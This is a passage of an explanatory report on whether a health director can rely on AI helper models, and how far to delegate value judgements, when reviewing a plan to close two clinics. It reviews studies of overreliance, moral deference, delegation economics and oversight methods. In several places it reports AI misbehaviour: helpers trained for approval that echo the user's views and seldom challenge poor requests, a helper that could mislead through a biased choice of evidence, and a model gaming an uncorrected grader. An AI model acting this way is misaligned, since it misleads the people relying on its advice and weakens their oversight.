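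Only one form of help clearly raised accuracy: showing people the search results and the quotations the model had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. In a further experiment with enough people to take majority answers, sending the difficult sentences to people who had this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

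Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because the further experiment was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round with practised participants, routing reached 90.3% when people worked unassisted and 90.5% when they saw the evidence, so the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the model's confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that helps people at first may therefore lower their accuracy a few weeks later, once they are practised.

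Several differences could explain why routing worked here but not for Shi and colleagues:

- Jain and colleagues studied one kind of task, and the model's confidence picked out a group of sentences on which people were better. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules across very different datasets.
- The fact-checking model could search, so it gave people material that would have taken them time to find. The helpers in the later study offered answers without searching.
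- Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably made routing look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

Overreliance appeared in both studies. People who saw a model's proposed answers together with its reasons did worse where the model was wrong.

The director could ask a helper for the pages that bear on a question and read them before asking for its conclusion. To check the staff costs, she would read the rota and the salary table. This keeps the helper's verdict from swaying her as she reads, but a biased selection of pages still could, and the fact-checking study did not test a helper that was trying to mislead. She could also ask for the strongest evidence on each side, but when Jain and colleagues tested a version of this, people shown two long opposing arguments did no better than without help.

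People do not always need to be shielded from a model's recommendation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined reviewers checking legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant fails to respond. Reviewers accepted some incorrect recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from following correct advice outweighed the losses. On most requirements, reviewers with the assistant did better than the assistant alone. Checking a specific legal requirement against a file is perhaps easier than detecting deception in a conversation.

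### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs that interrupt automatic acceptance: a 30-second wait before the advice appeared, and a button people had to press to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

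When the AI was wrong, people without advice found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation found it 8% of the time. People using the three interrupting designs found it 27% of the time, which recovered almost half of the lost accuracy. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others, so the benefit may come as much from the pause as from writing an answer down. Across all the questions, people were no more accurate with the interrupting designs than with simple explanations, and they found the interrupting designs more complex.

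People tend to move towards an AI's advice even after giving their own answer. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated a percentage, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. On average, the final estimate was about halfway between the first two. Participants moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not doing so made them more accurate, although averaging two estimates is often sensible.

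A trial with doctors found no clear advantage in making an assessment before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians either to consult a customised GPT-4 from the start or to write their own assessment first. Clinicians who began with the AI scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases and those who began alone scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians scored with conventional resources. The AI alone scored at least 87%, so following it was unlikely to lower a clinician's score in this trial.

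Clinicians in the trial who answered first then pasted their assessment into the AI. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering that assessment, but the researchers saw signs that the clinician's answer influenced its analysis anyway. If the director wants a second opinion, she should therefore keep her first view out of the helper's prompt.

She may also become attached to that first view. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians tended to stick to the list of possible diagnoses they had made before receiving help. Deciding first may add little time, though. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that people reading medical images took no longer when they made a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice, but they rated the advice as less useful.

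Writing the answer down also has a benefit that these accuracy scores don't measure. If the director records that the plan fails because of the longest journeys, and later approves it after reading a helper's assessment, she can compare the two verdicts and ask what changed her mind. Without the record, she might not notice the change. The reason might be a fact she had missed, such as a free bus for the 2,000 patients, or only a more favourable description of the same facts.

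She can't form a useful first view of a 600-page plan without help, but she can get that help in stages. Helpers could first report how many patients would gain or lose, by how much, and which treatments would disappear. She would then write a provisional verdict before asking any helper whether the plan is acceptable.

### Prompts that force reflection

Reviewers can also be made to answer questions about a plan before they approve it. This seems especially useful for plans written by AI, which people often take at face value. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced software developers treated an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

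*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two such prompts on 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One prompt asked people to pick a step and name what the AI must have assumed. The other asked them to identify the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some people answered both prompts and some answered neither.

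People who named assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who considered what might go wrong, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no prompt. The paper's summary nevertheless presents the difference between the two groups as evidence that naming assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, naming assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. The experiment therefore gives the director little reason to expect that either prompt would protect her from overreliance.

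Results elsewhere are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

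How easily the director can check a helper's answer may matter more than how the prompt is worded. If the answer is that the mobile unit needs 18 staff, with a reference to the rota on page 412, she can check it in a minute. If the answer is that the remaining services add up to decent care, with three pages of reasons, checking it properly could take as long as forming her own view, and she will be tempted to accept it because the reasons sound sensible.

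## The case for and against delegating the value judgements

If the director commits to an answer before reading a helper's advice, her verdict remains her own. She could instead let a helper make the value judgements as well, by asking it whether saving 4 million a year justifies the longer journeys and acting on its answer.

People object to delegating value judgements to a helper model for two reasons. The epistemic reason is that the helper lacks information about what the director cares about, so it may answer wrongly. The authority reason is that the decision is the director's to make, even if the helper can predict her answer correctly.

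### What a perfect prediction leaves open

Suppose a helper could predict the verdict the director would reach on any plan after a month of study. The epistemic reason for leaving the value judgements to her would disappear, but the authority reason would be as strong as before. A man who knows how his wife will vote still can't cast her ballot. Similarly, the health authority appointed the director to decide, its board can question her, and patients can complain to her, whether or not anyone could have predicted her decision.

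A helper could also predict the wrong person's values perfectly. The director decides on behalf of 20,000 patients, and if she has always owned a car, she may care less about bus journeys than they do. A helper that predicts her judgements perfectly will reproduce that blind spot. Somebody has to decide whose values the helper should predict, and making it more accurate doesn't answer that question.

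Conversely, people can have authority without much knowledge. A helper model given ten years of rural patients' complaints may be better than a newly appointed director at predicting what those patients value. She should consult it, but the decision would still be hers.

The authority reason does not rule out all delegation, because people with authority hand parts of it to others all the time. The director might let a deputy approve any repair under 5,000, including the small value judgements this involves. She has chosen what to hand over, and she can take it back. But if a helper picks its own standard for an "adequate" mobile unit and she doesn't notice, it is making a value judgement she never chose to delegate.

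### Learning values from past choices

The case for delegation starts with the fact that people's choices reveal what they care about. If the director has often paid to shorten patients' journeys when this cost less than 100 for each hour saved, and refused when it cost more, a helper could learn this rate from her records. It might even apply the rate more consistently than she does, since she may be less generous by late afternoon than in the morning.

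*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how many judgements it takes to teach a model an expert's standards. One small model learned to write short stories, and another learned to plan AI alignment experiments. A grader based on the same small model scored the work, and the researchers repeatedly corrected the grader using an expert's written feedback. When they retrained the grader on this feedback, the model that planned experiments improved as much as it did when the expert scored everything, with a tenth as many expert judgements. In the story-writing experiment, a grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the written reasons, was much less robust.

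The "expert" was a stronger AI model, so the experiment shows that a grader can learn a judge's standards, but not that it can learn a person's values. A method that reduced the number of expert judgements by putting the expert's standards into the grader's instructions still used about 3,000 of them, and achieved at most 35% of the possible improvement in the stories. When a model trained against an uncorrected grader, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, much as the real score collapsed in the Atari experiment.

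The helper's predictions may also be wrong when a plan involves larger changes than the director has judged before. Under the clinic plan, the 2,000 patients would lose 8,000 hours a year, which the helper values at 800,000 using the rate of 100 an hour. The other 18,000 would gain 10,800 hours, worth 1.08 million. Adding the saving of 4 million, the helper predicts that the director will happily approve. But all her earlier choices were about changes of ten minutes or less. After studying the longest journeys, she may decide that an extra 40 minutes a visit for those patients is as bad as losing 4 million a year and that saving six minutes is worth nothing, which would make the plan no better than leaving the clinics alone.

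The helper could have gone wrong for either of two reasons. The director may have always thought that long delays were disproportionately bad, but her records never showed it because no earlier plan had caused one. In that case, the plan fell outside the helper's data, and a few well-chosen questions would have revealed her view. Or she may have had no view about such delays until she studied this plan, so even a complete record of her past choices would not have contained the answer.

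A good enough model might still predict the view she would form, but it would have to predict how she would respond to each piece of evidence and each conversation along the way. If two honest debates about the same plan can lead her to different verdicts, there may be no single answer to what she would decide until someone specifies which debate she hears, and that choice would partly determine the verdict.

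### How well models predict expert judgement

There is little direct evidence on whether models can predict a person's trade-offs. On the dataset about alignment and values that Shi and colleagues used, two models matched users' preferences about as often as guessing would. Research planning is a richer test because experts choosing a project must weigh its importance against its chances of success.

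Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether models, given two AI safety research proposals, could tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions about safety problems. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

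At first the researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time with preferences that another researcher held with strong confidence. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. To estimate how well other experts would do on this test, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion. These scores favoured the proposal that the confident researcher preferred 77% of the time.

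The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and no other model scored higher than chance could explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

A low score need not mean that a model has different values. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement:

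| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

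Only about a fifth of the disagreements, those over weights, are clearly about what matters. A model could fail the test because it mispredicts which experiments will work, even if it weighs importance against novelty exactly as the researchers do. The test is also a poor measure of contested values, because its selection of pairs favours cases on which experts are likely to agree. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so their choices may differ from those they would make after a week's thought.

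In the same test, showing models examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models but not others. In their explanations, models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like. A helper that studied the director's record in this way might learn that she likes buses without learning why.

### When somebody has already chosen the goal

Models do much better once people have decided what counts as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

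The same pattern appears when models design experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed research problems and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, though the margin of error is 1.15 to 4.37. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

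These results are strong evidence that models can find good ways to reach a goal. They are much weaker evidence that models can make value judgements, because people had already decided that deception was worth reducing and how to measure the reduction. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes delegating tasks whose numerical results are easy to check, and notes that human researchers would still need to decide which numbers are worth maximising. Similarly, a helper might find a cheaper route for the mobile unit than any human planner could, but the director would still decide how long a journey is acceptable.

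TASTE mixes forecasts with values, and its labels are the opinions of a small group, so it doesn't show that models can't make value judgements. The study by Chen and colleagues also doesn't show that models can do everything else. Even if a later model matched TASTE's labels 90% of the time, the researchers might still reasonably want to choose their own projects.

### Writing the values down

If examples are an unreliable way to teach values, the director could write principles instead. One principle might be that no patient should lose more than 30 minutes a visit to save money. A committee may apply such a principle to one village and forget it for the next. A helper can check every village against the principle, and people can read it and object before anyone applies it.

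American hospitals use a rule of this kind to allocate kidneys. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and advocates objected to the old system, partly because it might treat elderly people unfairly. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years. The public helped set the trade-offs, which the formula could then apply to each patient without a new consultation.

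Unlike a formula, a language model that interprets written principles may give different answers for the same inputs. In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The instructions also asked judges not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

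The model scored a quarter where guessing would score half, which suggests that it was applying its own standard fairly steadily. Consistency therefore helps only if the model is consistent about the right thing. Written principles also conflict. If the director adds that the authority must not overspend, somebody has to decide which principle takes priority when the budget can't pay for short journeys. She can write a third principle to settle this, but she is unlikely to foresee every conflict.

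### Representing more people than one evaluator

A single director's views poorly represent those of 20,000 patients. Models can read the opinions of thousands of people, which is a reason to delegate the value judgements even if models can't predict what the director would decide.

Leike proposed something similar in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). A small group, chosen to represent the public, would deliberate about questions of value with help from AI. Developers would record many such deliberations and train a language model to imitate them. The model would then simulate how a representative group would discuss a new question and what the group would conclude. Real citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive, so the public can seldom deliberate about a decision as small as one about two clinics, but a simulation could cover far more decisions.

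AI can also help real people reach agreement. Tessler and colleagues discuss the Habermas Machine, a system that some of them built at Google DeepMind. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express common ground. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system runs a simulated election using these predictions and shows the group the winning draft. The members criticise it, the system revises it, and they vote.

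In the original experiments, participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. The simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement, which suggests that the predictions were informative about what people wanted. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

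Whether extra weight for a minority is good or bad depends on one's values, and so does the choice of rule for counting the votes. Suppose ten patients rate two proposals from 1 to 7, and nine of the ten would gain from the clinic plan.

| Proposal | Each of the nine | The tenth | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close both clinics | 7 | 1 | 6.4 | 1 |
| Keep one clinic open | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 |

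Closing both clinics wins if the option with the highest average rating is chosen, and keeping one open wins if the rule protects whoever is least satisfied. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine explored both kinds of rule. The later version uses only rankings, so that nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Nine out of ten patients rank closing both clinics first, so a majority rule will choose it. Even if the models predict every rating correctly, somebody still has to choose the rule.

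Mediation and simulation also use predictions differently. The Habermas Machine uses them to choose which draft to show people, who can then reject it, so a wrong prediction wastes a few minutes. In Leike's scheme, a simulated public would answer questions that the real public has never discussed, so a wrong prediction may go unnoticed. The simulation also can't learn unrecorded facts from a patient, such as that one village shares a single car.

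Neither method removes hard trade-offs. A group can strongly agree that rural patients deserve good care without deciding how much money to spend on it. Statements may attract wide support partly because they leave such decisions open, so the director should check whether a consensus answers her question.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Philosophers disagree about whether the director could properly take a helper's word on these matters, even if it judged them better than she did. Their debate is about moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because someone else says it is true, without seeing for oneself why. They mostly discuss human advisers, although Robert Howell has imagined a "Google Morals" service that answers people's moral questions.

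Sarah McGrath concentrates on pure cases of moral deference, in which a person already knows the relevant non-moral facts and takes someone else's word on the moral question. Most people will take an expert's word about tomorrow's weather, but they find it odd if someone says, "I have no idea why eating meat is wrong, but a reliable friend told me that it is." If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, this reluctance to defer is puzzling. One possible explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify, because moral judgements can't be independently checked the way a forecast can be checked against the next day's weather.

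Alison Hills accepts that a person can learn from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong, but holds that such a person still lacks moral understanding. They can't explain why it is wrong or work out what follows for a slightly different case. Hills thinks this understanding matters for acting well, because a good person responds to the reasons that make an action right.

David Enoch defends deference by pointing to the people a mistake would hurt. In his central example, a person has a friend who has proved better at judging whether wars are justified. Someone who insists on their own judgement in that situation exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged. If a helper would be right about the clinics 90% of the time and the director 70% of the time, relying on her own judgement triples the risk of wronging the patients, from 10% to 30%. Accepting that risk so that she could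 feel she had understood the matter herself would be self-indulgent.

Enoch's argument seems stronger than Hills's for a public decision, since the patients' care matters more than the director's moral character. But it depends on evidence that the helper is the better judge. The person in Enoch's example has such evidence, because he has come to agree with his friend in hindsight. The director would need a similar record of cases in which she disagreed with the helper and later concluded that it had been right. Agreement with experts on pairs of research proposals can't provide this evidence, and a score of 60% would not be encouraging even if it could.

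Hills's point still has some practical importance even if Enoch is right. A director who has only the helper's verdict won't know whether it still holds if a bus company offers a free service or the authority proposes to close a third clinic. She could ask the helper again each time, but she couldn't tell when its answers stopped making sense.

The objection largely disappears when the helper gives advice. Hills distinguishes taking a moral claim on trust from using what someone says to think the question through. For example, a helper might point out that the 2,000 patients already live furthest from a hospital, so the people who lose most under the plan already have the least access to care. If the director sees why this matters and changes her mind, she understands the reason as well as if she had thought of it herself.

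Paulina Sliwa, another defender of moral testimony, argues that ordinary advice often involves some deference. People often ask a friend what to do because they know that anger or self-interest is clouding their judgement. They rely partly on the friend's word, and few of us think worse of them for it. More worryingly, the experiments on overreliance suggest that people may defer to a model's conclusion while believing that its reasons persuaded them. The director could check whether she is doing this by closing the helper's report, writing down the reason in her own words and naming a fact that would defeat it.

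A helper that predicts what the director herself would decide raises a different problem. Following it isn't moral deference in the usual sense, because it doesn't offer her a moral opinion. If her values are poor, an accurate prediction will reflect them, and Enoch's argument gives her no reason to follow it.

### Who answers for the decision

None of these philosophers' arguments about deference settles who has the authority to decide. Excellent moral judgement does not give an adviser the right to close a clinic. Whoever has that right usually also has a duty to answer for the result, and delegation can make it unclear who has that duty.

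Suppose the director lets a helper model decide whether the saving justifies the longer journeys, and several patients stop treatment and become seriously ill. She may say she followed a system with a good record. The developer may reply that it sold a tool for predicting preferences and never recommended closing anything. Nobody can fire the model or expect it to make amends. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" of this kind in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, which weakens the usual grounds for blaming them.

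An institution can partly close the gap with a rule that whoever delegates a decision answers for it. Managers already answer for their deputies, and the rule would give the director a strong reason to choose her helpers carefully. It settles who loses their job or pays compensation, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can justify the decision to the people it affects.

At a public meeting, one of the 2,000 patients might ask the director why saving money was worth four hours of his time every year. She could tell him that a model had predicted she would think so. The prediction might be accurate, but he asked for her reasons, and she would still have to work them out.

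## Deciding which judgements to delegate

The director will owe that patient her own reasons, but she can't work out every answer in a 600-page plan herself. For each sub-judgement, she can rely on a helper, rely on it after a check, or answer alone. Seven tests can help her choose:

- Can someone check the answer with much less effort than it takes to work it out?
- Do informed people agree on the answer?
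- Would a wrong answer change the verdict on the plan?
- Does the answer depend on how other questions turn out?
- Did training reward the helper for pleasing whoever judged its answers?
- Can the authority undo the decision if the answer proves wrong?
- Whose decision is it?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists verifiability, subjectivity and reversibility among eleven characteristics of a task that matter when someone delegates it. These correspond to the tests of checking, agreement and reversibility. The test of agreement also follows Bowkis and colleagues' definition of a crisp task, and the test about training follows their argument about the errors that survive training for human approval. The test of dependence adapts the independence conditions behind additive value models. This report proposes the other two tests, a possible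 change of verdict and the director's authority, and the combination of all seven.

The director should not add up the results. If a decision is hers because of her office, a helper has no right to make it, however well it does on the other six tests. Those tests mostly determine how much checking an answer needs, and one bad result can outweigh several good ones. Even an undisputed answer deserves careful checking if the verdict depends on it and nobody could reopen the clinics.

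### Delegating what someone can verify

Under the framework's main safety rule, "contract-first decomposition", a system delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system splits the task further until each part can be checked with a method such as a formal proof or an automated test.

This works for a budget, but some questions, such as whether the remaining services together provide decent care, stay subjective however finely anyone splits them. Tomašev and colleagues partly allow for this elsewhere in the paper by expecting highly subjective tasks to need a person who specifies the values and gives repeated feedback.

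They also use reversibility to decide when a system should involve a person. The system can automatically assign a failed task to another agent if the effects are easy to undo, but it should stop or call a human if the failure is serious and irreversible. In the director's case, a helper could redo a faulty summary without asking her, but it should never send closure notices.

Calling her too often would also be a problem, because people who receive constant requests for approval start to approve them without thinking, which is known as alarm fatigue. The framework therefore increases human effort only for tasks that are uncertain or critical. It also warns against a "moral crumple zone", in which people with no real control serve mainly to take the blame. It suggests sometimes giving people work that an AI could do, so that they keep the skill to judge it. For example, the director might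 work out the cost of one small plan by hand each year.

### The economics of delegation

Economists have studied when someone with authority should leave a decision to a better-informed subordinate whose aims differ from theirs. The literature goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s and his *On The Theory of Delegation*. Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000) works through a simple version of this problem that fits a decision about the mobile unit.

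Suppose the director has to set the unit's weekly hours. She thinks the right number is equally likely to be anything between 20 and 80. The unit's manager knows the right number but would always choose 10 hours more, because a bigger service helps his career. Her loss is the square of the gap between the hours chosen and the right number, so a gap of 10 hours means a loss of 100 and a gap of 20 means a loss of 400.

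If she decides alone, her best choice is 50, and her average loss is the variance of what she doesn't know, 60²/12 = 300. If the manager decides, her loss is always 10² = 100, so she should delegate. With squared losses, delegating is better than deciding alone whenever the squared difference in preferences is smaller than the variance. Here, deciding alone would be better only if the manager's bias exceeded 17.3 hours.

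She could also ask the manager for the right number and then decide herself. But she knows that if she believed him, he would add 10 to the right number. The most informative arrangement that both would stick to is for him to say only whether the right number is above or below 30, and for her to choose 55 if it is above and 25 if it is below. When the right number is exactly 30, he wants 40, which is 15 hours from both of her choices, so he has no reason to mislead her. Her average loss under this arrangement is 175, which is worse than letting him decide.

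Holmström's solution was to delegate within limits. The director lets the manager choose any number of hours up to a cap, which stops the manager from choosing too many when the right number is high.

| Arrangement | Average loss if the manager wants 10 extra hours | Average loss if he wants 20 extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Director decides alone | 300 | 300 |
| Manager advises, director decides | 175 | 300 |
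| Manager decides | 100 | 400 |
| Manager decides up to the best cap | 78 (cap of 70 hours) | 222 (cap of 60 hours) |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) reached a similar conclusion in a more general model. A principal (the person with authority) does better by delegating to an agent (the subordinate) than by asking the agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

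Advice does better when the choice is yes or no, as when the director approves or rejects a plan. *Accept or Reject* finds that, for such choices, an uninformed principal who takes advice but makes the final decision gets the same outcome as one who delegates. In both cases, the agent recommends some bad projects along with enough good ones to make acceptance worthwhile. A more biased agent gets more bad projects accepted.

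Keeping the final say is therefore worth little to someone who knows nothing about the plan. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal who has learned enough about the options picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she does best to approve the agent's proposal, provided their aims are not too far apart. If an overloaded director learns enough in 20% of cases and her adviser does in 90%, she approves the adviser's proposal without knowing enough to judge it 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, so the adviser has most of the real authority even though she keeps all the formal authority.

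In this model, handing over formal authority makes an employee work harder to find good projects, because he knows that nobody will overrule him.

*Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) is also relevant to the test of dependence. It studied two linked activities and found that sharing control with an agent can be best when the activities complement each other, but never when they are substitutes, because sharing control over substitutes makes communication between the two people worse. The village's clinic and ambulance are substitutes, so this is a reason to judge them together, separate from the one about adding up values.

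These models suggest delegating more to agents whose aims are close to yours and delegating more when you know less. Anesi and Seidmann's *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2009) shows that both rules can fail when only a limited number of situations are possible. Many of the director's questions have only a few possible answers, so she should treat the rules as rough guides.

### Where helper models break the assumptions

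The calculation about hours assumes that the director knows how far the manager's preferences differ from hers, and even the best cap depends on that difference. She can guess a manager's bias from his interests, but she has no comparable way to guess a helper's. Knowing that a helper is unbiased on average isn't enough either. If it chooses 20 hours too many half the time and 20 too few the other half, its average bias is zero, but her loss, the square of the error, is 400 every time.

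The manager also knew the right answer, but helpers make mistakes. If a helper has a bias of 10 hours and its random errors have a standard deviation of 15 hours, her average loss from delegating is 10² + 15² = 325, which is more than the 300 she loses by guessing.

A helper that learned to win approval is harder still to fit into the model. Its bias may favour whatever the user already believes, so it can change from one user to the next. Tomašev and colleagues note that such a helper may also be less likely to challenge a poor request. The director can test for this bias by asking the same question in two new conversations, hinting in one that she favours the plan and in the other that she opposes it. If the estimate of lost patients changes with the hint, that is evidence of the helper's bias, and she has learned very little about the patients.

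Choosing squared loss is itself a value judgement. It penalises 10 hours too few exactly as much as 10 too many, although too few is worse for a patient who misses dialysis as a result. The model also assumes that the director has settled preferences, which the agent may not share. But she had no settled view on the longest journeys until she studied the plan, so before then there was nothing to measure a helper's bias against.

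Finally, the benefit Aghion and Tirole find in handing over formal authority largely disappears, because a helper will search without being promised control. She can let it investigate as much as she likes and still keep the decision. The economic models also leave out her duty to decide, since they would have her delegate every decision to an agent with perfect information and preferences identical to hers.

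### Learning when to defer

Computer scientists have tried to learn from data how to divide the work. In "learning to defer", a model learns to answer some cases and pass the rest to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave a method that later work has built on.

If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to pass a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. For instance, a model that is 80% sure a road is passable should defer to an engineer who is right about such roads 90% of the time.

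Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each past case, training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer and, if the expert got the case right, to "defer" as well. With ideal training, the two probabilities for the road end up in the ratio 80 to 90, so the model defers.

Training the model together with the rule for when it defers can give better results than training the model first and adding the rule afterwards. Suppose half of all roads are urban and half are rural, and the engineer is right about 95% of the urban ones and 60% of the rural ones. A simple model trained on all the roads might be right 75% of the time on both kinds. If it handles the rural roads and leaves the urban ones to the engineer, together they are right 85% of the time. A model trained together with the rule could learn to ignore urban roads and might reach 90% on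 rural ones, and the pair would then be right 92.5% of the time.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, using simulated experts in many of the tests. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later extensions to several experts, numerical predictions and several tasks at once. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) continues this work.

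All this requires many past cases with a record of both the expert's decision and the right answer. The director might have such records for thousands of journeys, but not for plans to close clinics, and a disputed trade-off has no right answer to record. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, simpler rules that compared confidence added almost nothing, even with recorded answers.

### Letting people assign the steps

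The user can also choose which steps to delegate. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a system that has an AI agent propose a research plan and lets the user assign each step to the agent or to themselves. They first interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted to keep the higher-level reasoning for themselves. One said that reading and tinkering were as helpful as the final result.

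People behaved differently when they used the system. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, most gave every step to the agent, including the higher-level steps that the system assigned to the researchers by default. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one mentioned a lack of time. Seven of the researchers then used the system on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and developing the central idea.

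The second group was small and had volunteered, so the change may not be typical. Still, the laboratory result suggests that people short of time may delegate judgements they had meant to keep. The director would benefit from writing down her allocation before the fortnight starts, while she isn't yet tired of the plan. Her preferences also don't show where her judgement is better than a helper's, since she might enjoy checking budgets but be bad at it.

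### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one person to check. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the fact that a specialist who can't identify the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure a patient has no heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

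The method could help the director check a forecast of lost patients. A helper has sorted several hundred people who vanished from a neighbouring district's records into four groups: moved away, died, joined another practice, or entered a care home. Four offices each hold records for one of these groups. For each person, the director picks an office at random and asks only whether that person is in its records. A yes shows which group the person belongs to, and a no rules out one of the four.

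Suppose the helper had chosen the excluded explanation in 10% of the cases where the office said no. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the excluded one, because there are three wrong explanations and the office was picked at random. The helper is therefore wrong about 30% of the time and right about 70%. With K options, and with q as the share of cases in which the helper avoided the excluded option, its estimated accuracy is

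(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 2.7 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the right answer, so the director needs more cases to reach the same precision. The director needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, but 71 times with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

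Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, their estimate from a mixture of right answers and excluded options was 77.97%, identical to the model's accuracy on the full set. On GPQA, a much smaller set of science questions, they estimated 65.1%, while the model's accuracy on the full set was 59.5%. They produced the excluded options from answer keys, so the experiments don't measure how often real specialists would exclude the right answer by mistake.

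The result estimates how often the helper is right but doesn't identify the cases where the helper is wrong. The method also needs a fixed list of options and a definite correct answer. Four board members could each reject a different way of trading minutes for money, but that wouldn't make the remaining one correct.

### Which answers could change the verdict

The director can save much of her effort by finding out which answers matter. In a sensitivity test, she changes one figure at a time until the verdict flips.

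The clinic plan passes when judged on travel time alone, because it saves 10,800 hours of travel a year and adds 8,000. It would fail if any figure in the table crossed the value in the third column.

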